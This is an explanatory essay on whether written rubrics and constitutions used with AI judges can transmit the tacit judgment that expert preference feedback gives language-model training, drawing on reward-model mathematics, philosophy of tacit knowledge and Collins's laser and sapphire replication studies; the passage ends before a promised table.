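# Can written evaluation criteria transmit the tacit judgment that expert feedback supplies?

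## How models learn from expert feedback and from written criteria

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from a first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A second stage, post-training, teaches it to answer questions usefully. In much of post-training, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The source of the scores therefore strongly influences how the finished model behaves.

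For tasks such as medical advice or legal drafting, where no program can check the answer, developers at first relied on people to score the model's work. In expert feedback, an expert judges the model's answers directly, typically by choosing the better of two, without stating a rule. Since 2022, and at a much faster pace since late 2024, developers have been writing the standards down and having another language model, called an AI judge, apply them. These written criteria take two main forms. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one task, that the judge uses to score an answer item by item. A constitution is a document of principles that apply across tasks.

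The worry about this change is that experts may know more than they can write. Tacit knowledge is knowledge or skill that people can pass on by contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words. A baker knows by touch when to stop kneading. The recipe says to knead "until smooth and elastic", which is accurate but doesn't much help someone who has never felt dough at that stage. An apprentice learns it in a few mornings of working beside the baker. If a physician's sense of a good answer is partly tacit, a model that learns from the physician's rubric may miss something that the physician's verdicts would have supplied.

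### Training on an expert's choices

The usual method for training on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and then training the language model to score well on that reward model without drifting too far from where it started.

To collect preferences, developers show a person one prompt and two answers from the model, and record which answer the person picks. They ask for a choice because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Both answers may be wrong, and the model can still learn from the person's choice of the less wrong one.

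A reward model is a model trained on such choices to predict which output people would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a person picks A is 50% if the two answers get equal numbers, about 73% if A's number is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the numbers, so adding 5 to every answer's number would not change any prediction. The reward model therefore learns which answers are better than others, but has no fixed point for "good enough".

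In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model could start producing kinds of answers that nobody compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

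Experts don't have to explain their choices in this process. This makes it attractive for transmitting tacit knowledge, because a reward model given enough pairs might learn a regularity that the experts respond to but have never named. In practice, some written criteria usually guide the choices too. The companies that supply the data work from what Lambert describes as intricate instruction documents, which spell out corner cases and priorities.

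### What a choice leaves out

An expert comparing two medical answers may notice that A has a better diagnosis and a kinder tone but a careless dose, yet the training data records only that the expert preferred A. Some early work at Anthropic let people mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that these marks still became a binary signal before they reached the reward model. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with the book, lists as one problem that preferences are multidimensional but "squashed into one number".

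More data helps, but only up to a limit. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) derives this limit for a simplified version of training, in which post-training decides which of a model's existing ways of answering it should use for each question. In a small example based on the paper's, suppose a model has three styles of answer and cannot tell three questions apart, so it must use one style for all of them. The true worth of each style is as follows.

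| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Style B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Style C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Style C is clearly the best one to use. But an expert who compares answers pair by pair will prefer A to C on two of the three questions, and A to B on two of the three, so the choices favour A. The expert knew that A was only slightly better than C on the first two questions and failed completely on the third. The choices don't record that knowledge, and asking the same expert to repeat them any number of times would not reveal it.

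Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. For any starting model and any method of learning from choices, there is some objective on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available styles. This holds even with unlimited, error-free choices. The proof concerns worst cases and doesn't show how often real objectives resemble them. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to mainly affect robust reasoning habits, such as going back to check a step, and say that training a model to follow instructions or to be safe may avoid it. One remedy they consider is to tell the people choosing which features to reward. That amounts to giving them a written criterion, and it works only if someone already knows which features matter.

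Experts' choices also reflect preferences they did not mean to convey. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, flattery, and answers that open well. A reward model cannot distinguish these from the qualities the experts meant to reward.

Written criteria will probably fail to capture everything an expert knows, but so will the expert's choices. It is therefore more useful for a developer to compare the criteria with the judgment that a reward model can learn from those one-bit choices.

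### Training on written criteria

Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to make marking consistent. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a set of criteria that are written in natural language, organized, divided into independent units, and individually checkable. They contrast this with holistic judgment, a single overall verdict, which an expert gives when choosing between two answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, except that a constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt and a rubric does so for a particular prompt. With a constitution, an AI judge typically replaces the person who chooses between two answers,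 and the rest of training is unchanged.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the rubric method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They took about 20,000 medical prompts, each with a reference answer, and had a language model turn each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An AI judge, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers using the rubric, and reinforcement learning made answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely. The AI judge and the rubric replace the reward model, and the rest of the training process is much the same.

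In the version that uses explicit arithmetic, the judge returns 1 or 0 for each item, and the score is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of items, w is an item's weight and c is the judge's verdict on it. An essential item weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A "pitfall" item, which describes a common mistake, weighs 0.9, and the answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

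One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. Suppose the model calculates 780 correctly and recommends 150, but doesn't explain the difference.

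| Rubric item | Category | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | 1 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 0 |
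| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 |

The weights add up to 5.3 and the satisfied items to 3.4, so the score is 3.4 / 5.3, or about 0.64.

Another answer might use the same formula and patient data but prescribe all 780 at once. If the judge gives it credit for only those two items, it scores 1.7 / 5.3, or about 0.32. A physician might well give it zero, because correct arithmetic doesn't make up for a harmful dose. The weighted sum can't reflect that judgment unless someone wrote it into the criteria. And since the update depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group, training would still reinforce an answer that scored 0.32 if most of the others scored lower.

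Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric with its category labels and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The judge weighs each failing case by case, so no one has to set numerical weights in advance. This reintroduces holistic judgment, guided by the rubric.

### Why developers moved towards written criteria

Price is the most obvious reason to look for alternatives to human feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one judgment by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A fairly small contract for human data costs about half a million dollars over six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the early batches. Human preferences also go out of date, because a model learns most from preferences between its own recent answers. A new version of the model therefore needs new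 preferences, whereas a rubric for a given prompt can score any model's answer.

The volume of judging also matters. With 20,000 prompts, 16 answers to each and an average of 7.5 rubric items, one pass through the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues would take about 2.4 million yes-or-no verdicts. No panel of physicians could supply those fast enough for a training run. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that AI judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps in a smaller run, on roughly 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. That figure excludes the time experts spend preparing criteria, which can be considerable. For example, clinicians wrote some 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a medical test set of 5,000 conversations.

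Written criteria are also easier to inspect than a reward model, which returns a score such as 1.7 with no explanation. A rubric shows which item the answer failed, and a developer who dislikes the result can reword that item or change its weight. Shan and Shao count this legibility and control among the main motives for the approach.

Reinforcement learning had made its most striking gains in mathematics and programming, where software can test whether the model's answer is correct. Rubrics also offered a way to do something similar for tasks with no checkable answer, by breaking "a good answer" into pieces that are nearly checkable. A rubric's weighted sum includes the older method as a special case, with a single item, "matches the known answer". According to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, rubrics caught on partly because they are useful wherever developers need to get domain expertise "trained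 into" a model. The approach also required models that could judge answers competently, which Lambert says arrived with the GPT-4 class.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, states that its developers stopped using conventional reward models, which rely on extensive human annotation, for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, they use rubric-guided data and have the model itself act as the judge, training it to judge better as well as to answer better. According to the report, this arrangement improved performance with only a small and varied set of human annotations.

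The experts' work has changed more than it has disappeared. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the startup Mercor places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of these contractors write rubrics, which Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing the bar exam. Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues did their research and which has a commercial interest in the matter, describes elevating people from preference labelers to architects of the criteria.

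The move from human to AI feedback, the training signal that an AI judge produces, is far from complete. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. Low noise is a limited advantage for written criteria, because collecting more data already reduces the effect of noise: one physician's errors matter little among thousands of other verdicts. More data doesn't correct an omission in a rubric, because the judge repeats it every time.

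### Three versions of the question

Whether an expert's judgment can be written down depends a good deal on who will read the text and what comes with it. The baker's line about smooth and elastic dough would help a colleague but not a novice. So there are three questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

**Can written criteria convey expert judgment on their own?** The test is whether a careful reader who doesn't know the field could judge well using only the text. Gunjal and colleagues aim for something close to this standard. They want every rubric item to be usable without outside context or specialist knowledge. If a rubric can meet that standard, the expert is no longer needed once it is finished, and any competent judge can apply it.

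A rubric may be able to convey expert judgment to a reader who already knows much of the field. An AI judge has usually learned from many textbooks, case reports and professional arguments in its first stage of training, so a line such as "recommends a safe starting dose" could be enough for it even though the line contains no dose. If the judge then does well, the reason might be the rubric or what the judge already knew, and running the same judge with and without the rubric can help separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues did this with judges of several sizes, asking each to tell an answer that practitioners had approved from a deliberately altered one. The rubric helped all of them, and it helped the smallest most. This would be expected if larger judges already knew some of what the rubric contains, although altered answers may be easier to catch than the faults that experts disagree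 about in practice.

**Can written criteria and examples together transmit tacit judgment?** Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics worked better when the model writing them could see a reference answer, and DeepSeek's developers kept their small set of human annotations. An example records an expert's judgment without stating a rule, so a method that needs examples still relies on some expert feedback. How much it relies on depends on the number of examples. Using twenty alongside a good rubric would still avoid most of the work of collecting expert feedback, but using a hundred thousand would not.

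## Why some judgment might resist being written down

A rubric item such as "recommends a safe starting dose" doesn't specify which doses are safe, so someone has to decide whether, for example, 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate is safe for the patient in question. The rubric could include a definition of "safe", but someone would have to interpret the words in that definition too. Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since the nineteenth century, often as a reason to think that rules can never replace skilled judgment. Sociologists who watched scientists at work raised a different problem, which is that experts leave out a great deal when they try to write down what they do.

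### The regress of rules

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue from 1895, is the best-known version of the difficulty. A tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this and has him write it down, but still won't draw the conclusion, because it has not yet accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises plus the new statement. Achilles writes that down too, and months later he is still adding statements. Each one gives the tortoise another premise to accept, but the tortoise still has to draw the conclusion itself.

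*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) extended the puzzle from logic to skill in general. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player may memorize them all and still play badly. He may fail to think of the right maxim when he needs it, to see that it fits the position, or to see how to apply it. He would also have to apply any further maxim about when to use the others. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is true.

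In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both his reading of the instruction and the teacher's equally well. More words could exclude this misreading, but there would always be others. Wittgenstein also saw that people can be surprised by rules they made themselves: "when we follow the rules, things do not turn out as we assumed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*). For example, a history department that gives a mark for each source cited will eventually give a high mark to an essay that cites twelve sources and uses none of them.

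The regress implies that rewording a rubric will move disagreement to the new wording. Suppose two examiners disagree about whether an essay is "well argued", and their department replaces the phrase with "supports its thesis with relevant evidence". They may now disagree about whether a particular quotation is relevant. Defining relevance would settle some cases and leave others open. This is still progress, since the examiners now disagree about less.

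Ryle thought written principles were useful to people who are still learning, and called them "banisters for toddlers". He also allowed that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person succeeds, but he denied that accepting this statement gives anyone the skill. He thought that giving good advice takes its own abilities to abstract, express and impress, so the best marker in a department may not be the best person to write its rubric.

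People cook from recipes every day, so the regress can't make written rules useless. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes only that people must be able to exercise at least some skills without instructions. Anyone following assembly instructions, for example, has to know how to use a screwdriver. If that skill needed instructions too, and so did the skill of following those, the series would never end. The regress stops when a reader can take the next step without further instructions, so it is a serious objection only to a rubric whose reader has no such skills.

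Some older computer programs came close to being such readers. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how the builders of "expert systems" in the 1980s interviewed specialists and turned their answers into code. The programs had little besides those rules with which to apply them. An AI judge, by contrast, picked up some ability to tell relevant quotations from irrelevant ones in training, along with English grammar, without anyone writing down how to do it. It can therefore apply the item about relevant evidence without consulting a further item. Whether or not this counts as understanding, the regress ends in the judge's unwritten competence, as it would in a human examiner's. The success of the rubric therefore depends on where that competence came from and whether it matches the competence of the expert who wrote the rubric.

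### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Ryle's distinction was long the standard view among philosophers. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, intellectualism, which holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. In a simple version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a woman knows how to swim if she knows of some way that she could swim. Part of the argument is that "Mary knows how to play the piano" seems to have the same grammatical form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", which means that she knows a true answer to a question.

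Intellectualists also have a reply to the regress. They say it begins only if using a piece of knowledge is always a further skilled act, and often it isn't. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob because she knows that this opens the door, and she needn't think about that fact. A newer form of the regress, which the encyclopedia traces to Brian Weatherson, avoids this reply because it doesn't assume that the skilled act is deliberate. People can be good or bad at applying the right maxim even when they don't do it on purpose. This form seems closer to what happens in marking. An examiner with an odd essay has to see which rubric items are relevant to it, and a good examiner often sees this without deliberating.

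If knowing how to do something were a matter of knowing truths, as intellectualists hold, one might expect rubrics to convey it, because people can write truths down. But when a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too," the beginner can correctly believe it and still sink. Intellectualists commonly answer that she knows the right fact in the wrong way. She would have to think of it under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about the stroke that enables her to perform it. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it brings back Ryle's knowing how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this answer doesn't solve the problem.

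Carlotta Pavese makes this idea more precise by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest steps that a particular system can already carry out, so a program written for one machine may not work on another. Rubric writers can use this comparison without taking a side in the philosophical debate. "Checks for contraindications" is one step for a pharmacist, but a first-year student would need a list of the drugs to look for, and a small AI judge might too.

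Even if intellectualism is entirely right, rubrics still face a difficulty, because some truths are hard to pass on in words. Stanley's own example is a punch-drunk boxer who can explain his technique only by acting it out and saying, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He knows that what he says is true, but a written copy of the sentence wouldn't teach anyone to box. Similarly, an examiner might hold up an essay and say, "This is what a bare pass looks like." Her remark would be true, but useless in a rubric that didn't include the essay. Intellectualism therefore fits rather well with the idea that written criteria need examples beside them.

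Evidence from brain injury suggests that learning a skill takes both instruction and practice. After surgery for epilepsy, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, which suggests that he acquired the skill without remembering facts about the task. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some intellectualists stress that HM could not begin any trial until someone had told him again what the task was.

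### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually can't say how. He added that witnesses can convey much of this knowledge to the police by choosing from a large collection of pictured noses and mouths. Expert feedback similarly lets physicians choose between answers they would have trouble describing.

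Polanyi thought the same was true of the higher work of science. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) summarizes his view that researchers can't fully explain how they made the many judgments that go into a result. Gourlay's *‘Tacit knowledge’* collects similar cases from other kinds of work. In one, a nurse felt that something was wrong with a patient after an operation. The doctor found nothing alarming in the vital signs, but the patient later died of complications. Someone using a rubric made only of vital signs would presumably have reached the same conclusion as the doctor.

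It is less clear how much expert judgment cannot be put into words. Gourlay found that researchers used "tacit knowledge" to mean several different things, including knowledge that people had once learned explicitly. Experienced physicians, for example, make many diagnoses immediately, without going through the biomedical reasoning they were taught, but they can recover that reasoning if the quick judgment seems not to work. A physician who says "I just know" about a routine answer might therefore give usable criteria when shown an answer on which her first impression fails.

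Experts may also make up criteria on the spot when asked for them. Taber describes Guy Claxton's objection to research on how children understand science. When a researcher asks a child about evaporation, the child may have no theory ready and invent one, which the researcher then reports as what the child believed all along. If a developer asks a physician for 7 to 20 rubric items, she might likewise produce a sincere and sensible list that has little to do with how she actually chooses between two answers.

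The tacit part of an expert's judgment may also be wrong. Gourlay cites research in which tacit knowledge included naive and mistaken theories. Taber recalls that many laboratories at first reported reproducing cold fusion and later withdrew most of those results, so many scientists' trained instincts were wrong at the same time. When an expert's judgment of an answer differs from the result of a rubric they wrote, the rubric may occasionally be the better guide.

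### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

A list by the sociologist Harry Collins is more useful than Polanyi's phrase for predicting what a rubric will leave out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins tried to explain why Western laboratories had taken some twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and he distinguished five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pick up by visiting one another.

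The simplest kind is *concealed knowledge*, which the expert could state but doesn't, either to protect a trick of the trade or because a journal article has no room for it. A rubric has limited room too, so an examiner who knows sixty ways for an essay on the causes of the First World War to go wrong may write down only the ten most common. A longer rubric would recover many of the others. Specialists may also hold back knowledge because they suspect that they are training their own replacements, and better terms might persuade them to share it.

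In cases of *mismatched salience*, people leave out important information unintentionally. A difficult new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that could matter. The person explaining it and the person learning it attend to different ones, so the first doesn't realize what needs saying and the second doesn't know what to ask. A physician writing a rubric about chest pain might reward the advice to call an ambulance but never think to penalize an answer that also suggests driving to the hospital, because no colleague of hers would suggest it, though a model might. According to Collins, the two sides solve this by watching each other work. For a rubric, that would mean the physician reads many of the model's real answers before she finishes, and more after training has changed what the model writes.

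*Ostensive knowledge* is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel something, but not through words, diagrams or photographs. Collins observes that there is no exact language for how much care an experimenter has to take. There is also none for how much reassurance to give in a reply to a frightened patient. A rubric writer will probably write "appropriately reassuring", which leaves the amount open. She would probably convey more by marking a sample reply as too soothing.

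*Unrecognized knowledge* passes from one person to another without either of them noticing. An examiner might, without realizing it, consistently give higher marks to essays that deal with the strongest objection early. Asking for her criteria wouldn't reveal this preference, but her choices between essays would. Such knowledge may become explicit later, as people understand the subject better. But an influence that an expert hasn't noticed could equally be a bias. The preference for longer answers that Lambert describes is often unrecognized, and a rubric is better without it.

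Collins calls the last kind *uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how, and they learned to do so by unconscious imitation. An essay rubric may include the item "reads as fluent English", although no examiner could write out all the rules behind her verdict. Collins found that this kind of knowledge played no major part in the sapphire case, because both groups of physicists already shared the language of science. A rubric can therefore omit such knowledge without harm only if its readers already have it, as fluent readers of the essay rubric do.

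People disagree about whether any knowledge is truly uncognizable. Reductionists hold that science will one day explain all human abilities through the physics and chemistry of the body and brain, in which case what seems uncognizable is only unrecognized for now. Others think that language is irreducibly social and that no account of the brain will explain it. Collins leaves the question open, partly because nobody fully understands these abilities yet, and partly because a developing science always has new experiments that people don't fully understand. The reductionists may well be right, but that would make little difference to someone writing a rubric, because a complete account of what happens in an examiner's neurons as she reads an essay would not give anyone criteria to apply to the next essay.

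The reductionist's point matters more for machines, whose knowledge doesn't have to be in sentences. According to Collins, one way a difficult procedure becomes routine is that someone packages it as a "turnkey" method that users can operate without the original skill. A trained AI judge is arguably such a package. Developers can copy it as easily as a document, even though nobody has put its competence into words.

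### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the book that Taber reviews, Collins sorted tacit knowledge again, this time by the reason it is tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because of how people relate to one another. It includes secrets, things people wrongly assume others know, and things nobody has yet thought to explain. The first four kinds on the 2001 list belong here. Collins says people could make this knowledge explicit with a bit more effort. Taber doubts that it should be called tacit at all. If a physician knows that an answer shouldn't send a patient with chest pain off in a car, her knowledge is explicit, and the person she hasn't told just lacks it.

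This is encouraging for written criteria, because people can repair any particular relational gap once someone sees that it matters. But they may not be able to repair every gap beforehand, because the number of things that might matter is indefinite and the author usually learns which ones do from flawed answers. A rubric for chest pain could improve for years and still lack an item that the next version of the model makes necessary.

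Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. People can walk without being able to describe the sequence of muscle contractions. Taber adds that learners get much of this knowledge from their own bodies, by wobbling on a bicycle until they stop falling off, and fairly little from other people. Judging a piece of writing requires little knowledge of this kind, so a rubric for essays should lose almost nothing here. Medicine is a partial exception. Suppose a rubric item requires that an answer "describes correctly how a rigid abdomen feels". A surgeon can compare the description with what she has felt, but an AI judge that has learned only from text has to compare it with other descriptions. That will often be enough, though the judge would repeat any mistake those descriptions share.

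Collins considers only the third kind, collective tacit knowledge, to be strong. A person can acquire it only by living in a society and taking part in its talk and practices. Taber's example is how close to walk to a stranger without seeming rude or threatening. The right distance varies between countries and shifts over time, and no formal code specifies it. A medical equivalent is how plainly to tell a patient that a disease is incurable. An item such as "states the prognosis in the first paragraph" would be good practice for some patients and cruel to others, and attitudes to it may change within a decade. "States the prognosis with appropriate tact" should last longer, but only because it leaves the whole decision to the reader. For collective knowledge, then, a rubric writer can expect to choose between precise items that are sometimes wrong and correct items that give almost no guidance.

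In the 2010 book Collins held that nobody can describe this knowledge and that machines can't have it. Taber isn't persuaded, because he thinks that if people can pick up the cues that make a remark tactful in one setting and rude in another, someone could in principle identify those cues, write them down and program them. He also rejects the idea that the knowledge is located in society and that individuals live off it like parasites, since a society's only source of knowledge is its people. Taber seems right about that, but a rubric writer can ignore where the knowledge is located. The practical question is whether anything other than a person brought up among people can acquire it, and language models have made that harder to answer than it was in 2010.

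### Where an AI judge's competence comes from

Collins has since revised his view of machines somewhat. In his 2024 article he says that language models come closer to reproducing socialization than any earlier kind of AI, because they absorb rules from what people write instead of depending on a programmer to supply them. He had long argued that immersion in a community's talk can replace much of its practice (he calls the result interactional expertise), so he could hardly dismiss a machine because it learned only from language.

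Collins's doubt is about the text that language models are trained on. A child grows up in a small group whose members mostly agree about what things are called and what is true, and a young scientist trains in a similarly small group. A language model takes in text from everyone at once. Collins argues that this works very well for fluency, because nearly everyone who writes is fluent, but much less well for substance, because writers on the internet disagree about nearly everything and many of them are wrong. His main example is from 2023, when ChatGPT gave him a list of six books he had supposedly written. One did not exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. Models have become far more accurate since then, and one of his reviewers pointed out that the example is dated. Collins concedes that he doesn't follow the technology closely.

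But the argument also suggests where an AI judge will match an expert, and this part has held up better. The judge has learned grammar from millions of competent writers, so an examiner can leave "fluent English" undefined. It has learned about drug doses from textbooks and guidelines as well as from a great deal of poor advice, but a published standard at least exists. It is likely to be weakest where experts agree but rarely publish, as perhaps with the signs that a patient has not understood what she was told. A rubric writer would do well to write most about these areas, although by Collins's reasoning they are also the hardest to put into words.

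AI judges have usually been trained on human feedback as well as text. Collins describes this feedback as "retrospective" socialization, in which people correct a model after it has already been trained on vast amounts of text. So when a developer replaces a panel of physicians with a rubric and an AI judge, the training still draws indirectly on the human verdicts used to train the judge. Those verdicts may well have come from people with no medical training. Collins cites a report that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled toxic text. Such workers can teach a model what most people find offensive, but not what a cancer specialist regards as a tactful prognosis.

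Suppose an AI judge has learned to equate tact with softness, but the specialist who wrote the rubric thinks a soft answer misleads the patient. Both would accept the item "states the prognosis with appropriate tact" but score the same answers differently. If the specialist added that tact includes clarity, the judge would apply its own idea of clarity. She may not discover the difference until she scores some answers herself and compares her scores with the judge's.

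## Laboratory studies of replication with and without personal contact

Unlike rubric writers, physicists who build a device from another laboratory's article usually find out quickly whether the text was enough, because the device either works or doesn't. Researchers have studied many such attempts, some made with the original team's help and others using only what that team had written.

### The TEA laser

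A gas laser produces light by passing an electric discharge through a gas. Higher gas pressure can give more power, but it also tends to make the discharge collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved this problem by using very short pulses that ran across the laser rather than along it. The device became known as the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days.

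Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build the TEA laser spread from Canada to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each laboratory who else was working on the device. To find any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications, and searched for articles that cited the original work. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citation search one, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed members of each laboratory at length and toured their equipment, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

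Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several people had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors' laboratory, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or moves of staff. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of knowledge, and four of them involved someone moving between laboratories for an extended period, such as on a fellowship or a student placement. The teacher also needed to have built the laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

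Laboratories often failed to build a working laser even after a visit, and had to go back or telephone with more questions. Collins thought this was inevitable, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One of the inventors had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A member of the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's success depended on its transformer's inductance, or how strongly the transformer resisted rapid changes in current. People then thought this inductance was insignificant, and he noticed its importance only because of his previous experience.

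In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives a clearer example of the same problem. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would be too high for the laser to work. The circuit diagram was accurate but didn't show the lengths of wires, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Those who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing what it was for.

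The experts could also ask for too much. One laboratory gave others the equations for an ideal electrode shape and left them with the impression that they had to machine it very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. Rubric writers can make the same mistake. A historian whose best students define their terms in the first paragraph might make that a requirement, and an examiner using her rubric would then mark down an excellent essay that defines them on page three.

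Collins later described the study as simpler than it was. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he recalls "a very clean result", in which people with working lasers had spent time with others who had one, and people whose lasers didn't work had not. But his original article reports many failures after visits. The article supports the claim that these laboratories needed contact, but not that contact was enough.

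### The quality of sapphire

Collins's later study of sapphire, the source of his list of five kinds of tacit knowledge, follows a single measurement between two research groups. They measured the quality factor, or Q, which is higher when a material's vibrations die away more slowly. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q to reduce noise. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, but for about twenty years nobody elsewhere measured more than about 5×10⁷.

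The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the standard formula for the time a vibration takes to fall to half its size is

t = Q × ln 2 / (π × 40,000) seconds

This gives about 37 minutes for the Moscow value and less than 5 minutes for the Western one.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing and records how the vibration fades. Most mistakes make Q look too low because they drain energy from the crystal, for instance through friction where the thread touches it. Very few make Q look too high, so a high reading is good evidence that the experimenter did the work well.

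In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow. One of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with it, but never got above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him about this, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece wasn't as good as he had told them.

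The Glasgow group kept going because watching the Russians work for a few days had convinced them that the Moscow results were genuine. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. After 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such value in the West. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which ruled out some Western scientists' suspicion that the explanation was special Russian crystals. By September, according to an early version of Collins's paper, a member of the Glasgow team had learned the technique well enough to repeat the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

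Collins describes in detail what the Glasgow group changed after working with Checkhov. The last column of this table gives a judgment about whether they could have learned the same thing from a written instruction.

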